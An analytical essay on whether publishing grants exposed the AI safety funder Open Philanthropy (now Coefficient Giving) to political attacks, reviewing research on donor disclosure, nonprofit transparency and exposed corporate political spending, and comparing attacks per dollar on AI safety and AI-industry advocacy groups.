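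Congress could adopt a narrower rule that requires agencies to publish each appointment of outside-funded staff and name whoever pays the salary. Agencies don't have to report these appointments to the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. The Government Accountability Office warned in 2022 that the office's data on them was incomplete, as Axios noted in *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024), and Cruz has already complained about the lack of records. The rule would treat Moskovitz, Schmidt and any company alike. Congress would need a separate rule for its own offices, where Horizon's fellows attracted the most attention.

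## Whether disclosure is penalised: studies and comparisons

People who say Open Philanthropy was penalised for its openness may mean that disclosure makes attacks easier to produce, because a critic can copy grants from a website instead of searching for them. They may instead mean that it makes attacks more frequent, or that it leaves the funder worse off overall, after counting the benefits of openness and the harms of secrecy. The first claim could be true without the other two, since a critic might have made the same attack with more effort, and a funder that attracts more attacks might still be better off overall.

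Researchers can test whether disclosure made attacks easier by checking where critics found their material and how long it would have taken to find it another way. To test whether disclosure made attacks more frequent, they need to compare the funder with similar funders that publish less, or with itself before and after it changed what it publishes. The overall effect is the hardest to measure, because it depends on whether legislators trust grantees, whether good applicants still seek grants, and how badly people would have reacted if secret grants had come out.

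The claim that disclosure saves critics effort is easy to accept. Weiss-Blatt took her amounts from funders' websites, and Cruz cited two grant pages. Tax returns would have given them much of the same information, but one or two years later. By contrast, reporters looking into the industry's influencers needed someone to make a mistake. The other two claims are much less certain, and nobody seems to have tested them on a foundation's grants. The nearest research is on political advertisements, companies and charities.

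### What naming donors does to a message

An early experiment in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013) showed people an attack advertisement from an unfamiliar group and varied what they learned about its donors. People who learned who the donors were became more supportive of the candidate under attack, so disclosure weakened the advertisement. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that attacks from unknown groups worked better than attacks from candidates, and that naming the donors removed this advantage. Disclosure gave groups with small donors no advantage over groups with large donors.

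The two teams then worked together on *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016). They recruited 2,020 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that pays people for small online tasks. Participants saw a professionally made advertisement attacking an invented state senator, and the wording at the end varied. One version said only that "USA Forward" had paid for it. Another added that the group did not disclose its donors, and another named four donors who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million.

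Every version of the advertisement lowered the senator's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale. But he kept more votes when the advertisement named the group's donors than when it said the group kept them secret. Saying that the donors were secret did not measurably weaken the advertisement.

This is the best experimental evidence that openness is penalised, but it is fairly weak, because the version with named donors did not differ significantly from the ordinary disclaimer or from no disclaimer. The advertisement also included a complaint about "special interests", which may have made all participants think about outside money.

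Everyone who watches an advertisement sees its disclaimer, but very few people look up a grant in a database. A Senate aide reading a RAND report won't see the funder's grant page unless someone sends it. The database therefore probably affects a grantee's credibility less from day to day than disclosure did in these experiments. But the 2016 experiment used invented donors, and a real billionaire with a known political record could harm a message more among people who dislike his politics.

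Those who benefit from a message are also protected when someone else delivers it. *Attacks without consequence?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) reports three experiments in which candidates gained from leaving attacks to outside groups, most likely because many voters did not connect the groups with the candidates. A foundation that works through grantees has similar protection until a critic points out the grant.

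Sponsors with poor reputations gain more from hiding behind a vague name than sponsors people already trust do. *Reading the Fine Print?*, by Lesenyie, tested advertisements about ballot measures and found that people generally treat unknown groups as credible, so a name like "Citizens for Safety" can make an untrustworthy sponsor more persuasive. "Build American AI" and "Humans First" are names of this kind.

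Whether any of this counts as a penalty is debatable. If viewers give an advertisement less weight because they know who paid for it, disclosure has arguably done its job. David Primo, a political economist, disagrees in *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure*, a review for Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors that opposes disclosure rules. He thinks donor names in advertisements may distort a debate by distracting from its substance. He has a point about technical research, which other experts can check regardless of who paid for it, but his argument is much weaker for a paid TikTok video, where viewers have little to judge by except the speaker's apparent sincerity.

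### Whether voters reward openness

In *Learning from Campaign Finance Information* (2021), Abby Wood, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that voters punish candidates who break disclosure rules and reward those who disclose more than the law requires.

In one of her survey experiments, 504 people read about two candidates in a state senate primary, and some also saw transparency grades. The candidate closer to the respondent's views got a C because groups with anonymous donors supported her, and her opponent got an A for disclosing more than required. The C lowered the first candidate's ratings by about 9 points, while the A raised her opponent's by about 4.

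In a larger experiment, 1,490 people chose between pairs of candidates whose features varied at random. Candidates who discouraged anonymous support were about 6 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those who accepted it. Missing filing deadlines lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by 12 points, while publishing more than the law required raised it by only about 2.

Wood's participants could compare an open candidate with a closed one, with an explanation of the difference. Readers of an attack on Open Philanthropy get neither the comparison nor the explanation. Fox News described the funder as "quietly funding" activists, although the grants were published, and critics seldom mention how little some industry groups publish. The database also discloses more than the law requires, and Wood's participants rewarded that kind of openness least.

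Primo's review gives reasons to expect disclosure to have even less effect. In his 2013 experiment, people given news articles and voter guides about a ballot measure were no better at identifying interest groups' positions when the articles included donor information. He also cites a 2023 study by Thomas Robinson, who found little sign that campaign finance information changed votes once people had other strong cues, such as a candidate's party.

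Robinson and Wood may both be right, because Wood studied primaries, where the candidates share a party. AI policy currently looks more like a primary, with super PACs on each side supporting both Democrats and Republicans. If the parties take opposite positions on AI, voters will probably care less about who disclosed what.

### What donors do

Research on charities looks more encouraging for openness. *Determinants and Consequences of Nonprofit Transparency* (Harris and Neely, 2021) began with more than 14,000 American nonprofits and found that the more transparent ones later received more money. According to The NonProfit Times' *Accountants Prove Transparency Boosts Giving*, nonprofits with a voluntary transparency seal received 53 percent more in contributions the following year. The researchers examined more than 6,300 organisations in detail and allowed for their size, governance,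 fundraising costs and outside ratings.

Candid, which issues the seal, has since repeated the study. Sato (2025), in *Transparency boosts contributions to nonprofits*, analysed 148,786 charities and found that those with a seal received 62 percent more in contributions than those without one. Candid has an obvious interest in this result. It is also hard to believe that the seal alone had this effect, since Candid says a charity can earn the lowest level in about 15 minutes. Both studies tried to account for differences between charities that seek a seal and those that don't, but a charity that applies for one may also be preparing a big fundraising drive. *The Impact of Transparency on Donations* describes the wider evidence as mixed and limited.

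These findings apply more to METR, which raises money from many sources, than to Open Philanthropy, which mostly gave away one couple's money. They are more relevant to Open Philanthropy now that it seeks other donors under its new name, Coefficient Giving. They give no sign that donors to ordinary charities dislike openness.

Transparency may be more valuable to charities when a government is hostile to them. In *Navigating Hostility*, Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss (2025) asked people to choose between international charities with different features. Government restrictions put donors off, but transparency countered this. *Programmatic Flexibility and Private Funding* cautions that donors respond unpredictably to crackdowns, though it still recommends transparency. A survey described in the Page Center's *What keeps donors with you when things get contentious?* found that in political disputes,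 listening and replying respectfully predicted donors' support better than financial transparency did. Answering questions about grants may therefore help more than publishing them, but Coefficient Giving has only sometimes answered such questions.

Donors may feel differently about publicity for themselves. *Disclosing disclosure* (2016) describes a planned experiment to test whether people would give less to campaigns after learning that their details would go online. It never took place because congressional candidates in 2012 were afraid to tell potential donors about the disclosure. Primo cites a survey in which almost 60 percent of people said they would think twice about giving to a ballot campaign if it meant disclosing their personal information.

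Actual donors seem less nervous about disclosure than survey respondents. USC Gould, Wood's law school, describes a comparison between states that strengthened their disclosure rules between the 2004 and 2008 elections and states that did not. The dropout rate among contributors was only about 2 percentage points higher than expected. It is easy to tell a survey that one would hesitate, so the smaller figure is probably a better guide to ordinary politics.

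The effect can be much larger where exposure is dangerous. Primo notes that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, lost 38 percent of its members in southern states between 1955 and 1957, and thinks demands for disclosure almost certainly caused part of the fall. AI safety donors face nothing like that danger, but the example is a good reason for Coefficient Giving to leave grants to people living under repressive governments out of its public database. The Brennan Center (2026) favours campaign disclosure but thinks the federal rules reveal too much about some donors while leaving others completely hidden.

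The clearest case in AI politics of a donor retreating after disclosure is on the industry's side, where Greg Brockman backed out of a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. They might never have known about his first gift if he had given the money to Build American AI instead. No comparable case has come to light among Open Philanthropy's donors or grantees.

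### When a secret comes out

Disclosing voluntarily may be unpleasant but still better than being exposed. In *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity*, Werner (2017) studied an accident in 2014 that revealed 91 companies' gifts to a nonprofit connected with the Republican Governors Association. He compared the stock returns of the 66 publicly traded companies with the returns normally expected around that date. On average, the shares did better than expected, especially in heavily regulated industries. They did worse at companies whose shareholders had recently proposed that the company disclose its political spending.

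A later study found the opposite average effect. Minefee, McDonnell and Werner (2021), in *Reexamining investor reaction to covert corporate political activity*, applied the same method to a 2011 leak of sponsors of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model state laws. According to Texas McCombs' *Companies Take Risks When Making Secret Political Contributions*, more than 59 percent of the 169 companies had negative returns, and average losses ranged from 0.06 to 2.66 percent, depending on the period. In Werner's view, the results differed because investors saw the governors' group as a source of useful access, while ALEC was already controversial.

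A foundation has no share price, and investors may welcome political spending that the public would dislike. But both studies found a worse reaction when shareholders had already asked for disclosure. An organisation that called itself "Open" for eleven years would probably also face a worse reaction if reporters caught it hiding a large political grant, and the headlines would mention its old name. The ALEC study also found that companies with a strong record of social responsibility suffered less, so Coefficient Giving's years of publishing grants might protect it if a withheld one became public.

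Ordinary people also react badly when they learn of a hidden sponsor. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) found that campaigns by corporate front groups persuaded people while the sponsor stayed hidden, but exposure erased the gains and damaged the sponsor's image. In the two experiments in *Poisoning the Well*, participants trusted advocacy groups in general less after learning that a local one was a front for a company or a think tank. If this also happens outside experiments, Build American AI's influencer campaign may have hurt Encode, and any deception at Humans First could hurt AI safety groups that had nothing to do with it.

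So far, the penalties for real exposure in AI politics look milder. The American Edge Project kept campaigning after reporters linked it to Facebook. Months after WIRED described Build American AI's influencers, a post in another influencer campaign named the group as its sponsor. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Transparency Boosts Donations Even for Struggling Charities, Study Finds*, Harris says that a charity can soften the fall in donations from a fraud scandal by being the first to speak about it.

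A donor deciding whether to hide has to weigh the cost of being open, *c*, against the cost of exposure, *L*, multiplied by the chance of exposure, *p*. Leaving aside any benefits of openness, secrecy is the cheaper choice only if

*p × L < c*.

If being exposed would do a donor five times as much damage as disclosing a grant openly, hiding the grant makes sense when the chance of getting caught is below one in five. Nobody knows that chance for industry donors, because grants that stay secret can't be counted. Exposure was close to certain for grants that Good Ventures paid for, because the foundation's tax returns disclosed them.

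### Attacks per dollar

If disclosure made attacks more frequent, the most open groups should attract the most hostility relative to their size. The table compares some of the main groups on both sides.

| Group | Openness | Known money | Hostile coverage or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | High for recipients | About $400 million for AI in 2025 | Frequent, including national media and members of Congress |
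| Survival and Flourishing Fund | High for recipients | About $29 million for AI in 2025 | Occasional |
| Packard Foundation | High for recipients | $450,000 to the Safe AI Forum, and support for METR | None prominent |
| Leading the Future | High for donors, low for vendors | At least $54 million | Frequent, including an election complaint |
| Build American AI | Low | One $10 million campaign | Several investigations |
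| Public First Action | Low, apart from Anthropic's gifts | $80 million raised | Some, including from a friendly publication |
| TechNet and NetChoice | Members public, payments private | Not known | Little over their funding |
| Humans First | Low | Not known | At least one long attack |

Openness does not predict hostility very well in these cases. Packard has attracted little notice even though it publishes its grants, and Build American AI has attracted a lot of notice despite publishing almost nothing.

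A rough count also suggests that Open Philanthropy's AI funding has drawn less criticism per dollar than Leading the Future and Build American AI. Seven prominent attacks on that funding came from Weiss-Blatt, Politico, Cruz, Sacks, Wojick, the Bull Moose Project and Bass. A generous estimate of Open Philanthropy's AI grants up to 2025 is $1 billion, or about one attack per $140 million. Leading the Future and Build American AI have also drawn seven investigations or complaints, from WIRED, The Intercept, Bellingcat, the Campaign Legal Center and, in three cases, the Midas Project or its staff. The two groups have about $64 million between them, or about one investigation or complaint per $9 million.

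By this measure, the industry's network attracted about 15 times as many attacks per dollar. The ratio is unreliable because another person would list different prominent attacks, and $1 million of election advertising is bound to attract more reporters than $1 million of technical research. Dividing by dollars also makes small groups look heavily attacked. A single hostile article would give a group with a $500,000 budget the highest rate in the table.

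A better study would search the same newspapers and websites for every group over the same months and have raters judge each article's tone without knowing how open the group was. Even then, it could not show that disclosure caused the difference. Coefficient Giving is the largest AI safety funder, depends mainly on one couple's money, has ties to effective altruism and Anthropic, and publishes its grants. Any of these features could explain the difference between it and Packard, because no funder of similar size has the same aims and politics but keeps its grants secret.

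Attacks can also change how open a group is. *Into the Dark*, by McDonnell and Werner, found that after a boycott, companies' political action committees gave less to campaigns, while their chief executives personally gave more and the companies spent more on lobbying. If groups become less open after being penalised for openness, a later comparison will understate the penalty.

### What else could explain the hostility

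Open Philanthropy's history is more informative than a comparison with other groups. It stopped writing detailed accounts of most grants in 2016 and most short summaries in 2025. Political attacks on its AI funding rose sharply in 2023 and grew in 2025 and 2026, so they increased while it was publishing less about each grant. The basic table was available throughout and may have been necessary for some of the attacks, but its availability can't explain their timing.

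Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published its grants for malaria, farm animals, scientific research and criminal justice in much the same way as its AI safety grants. Critics have mostly ignored the malaria grants, except to say that the AI money should have gone there too. Criminal justice and AI attracted attacks because people strongly disagree about them. The size of the grants is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the global health grants are larger. But the funder's size probably explains why critics of AI safety start with it rather than a smaller fund.

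Dependence on one donor gives critics a simpler story, but having several donors hasn't prevented attacks. Bass attacked METR despite its many supporters, and critics have treated Jaan Tallinn's smaller network much as they have treated Moskovitz's.

The FTX scandal has probably given critics of AI groups a useful association more than a reason to attack. The timing fits, since FTX collapsed in November 2022 and hostile coverage grew the following year. But OpenAI also released ChatGPT that November, and public interest in AI would have brought more scrutiny anyway. The antimalarial charities that GiveWell recommends also have close ties to effective altruism, and they have escaped most of this hostility.

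Moskovitz's political donations, apparently none of them to Republicans, help explain why so many of the attacks come from the right. They don't explain Politico's reporting as well, or the letter to NIST, which a senior Democrat also signed. Cruz also targeted groups with other funders.

The Anthropic shares matter most to the recent attacks. Politico mentioned them in 2023, but Bass based his whole case on them in 2026, after their estimated value had risen into the billions. Neither the shares nor the political donations appear in the grants database, so deleting it would not have changed either story.

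The groups' political aims probably explain more of the pattern than any of these. The rules in dispute could cost companies a lot of money, so AI safety groups and Leading the Future both have determined opponents, who attack groups whether or not they name their donors. OpenAI, for example, subpoenaed groups whose donors it could not look up.

Coefficient Giving's records would allow a much better test. The backlog that delayed some grant pages probably had little to do with how controversial a grant was, so a researcher could check whether hostile articles about a grantee became more common just after its page appeared, compared with grantees whose pages had not yet been published. That would provide hundreds of cases instead of a single funder's. Few grantees attract national attention, so the researcher would need to include newsletters and social media posts.

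### The argument over fuller write-ups

Donors and grantmakers in effective altruism have argued for years over whether Open Philanthropy should explain its grants at greater length. Most are friendly to the organisation, but they complain that a single paragraph about a grant of several million dollars gives them too little to assess.

People who want more disclosure point to GiveWell, which publishes its calculations in detail. Readers have found mistakes in them, and GiveWell has revised estimates and dropped programmes after criticism, yet its reputation remains good. They contrast this with Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that an effective altruist charity bought as a conference venue with Open Philanthropy's money. People argued fiercely about the purchase before Open Philanthropy had published even a short summary, when they knew the price but had little explanation of why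 the house might be worth it.

Others fear that fuller write-ups would start arguments that nobody has time to finish. Any long analysis contains errors, and once a critic finds one, staff must either spend time answering or appear to have no answer. One supporter who had read some of the internal analyses thought they were good and would like them all published, but he wanted readers to treat them like open-source software, where people expect faults and help fix them. Effective altruists often hold their own organisations to a higher standard than people apply to open-source software.

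Detailed disclosure is also harder for funders that make many grants. A research-heavy charity incubator can publish a detailed report on each of the four to eight organisations it starts in a year. The Long-Term Future Fund could write detailed reasons for each grant when it made 27 in a round, but it now makes about 200 a year and explains most of these in a single sentence.

Several people have suggested that Open Philanthropy publish parts of a grantee's application, which would take almost no extra work, or write a few paragraphs about each grant over $1 million. One commenter argued that an error in a five-paragraph summary is more likely to matter than one in a 30-page analysis, so readers' corrections would be more useful. Another suggested publishing small pieces of analysis before a grant decision, when corrections could still change it.

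The best approach to disclosure may differ by type of grant. An application from a policy group could reveal which legislators it plans to approach, and a hostile senator could quote a programme officer's private doubts about the group. Publishing a technical research plan carries much less of that risk, and a few more paragraphs about a technical grant would give critics little to use, though some security work would need to stay private.
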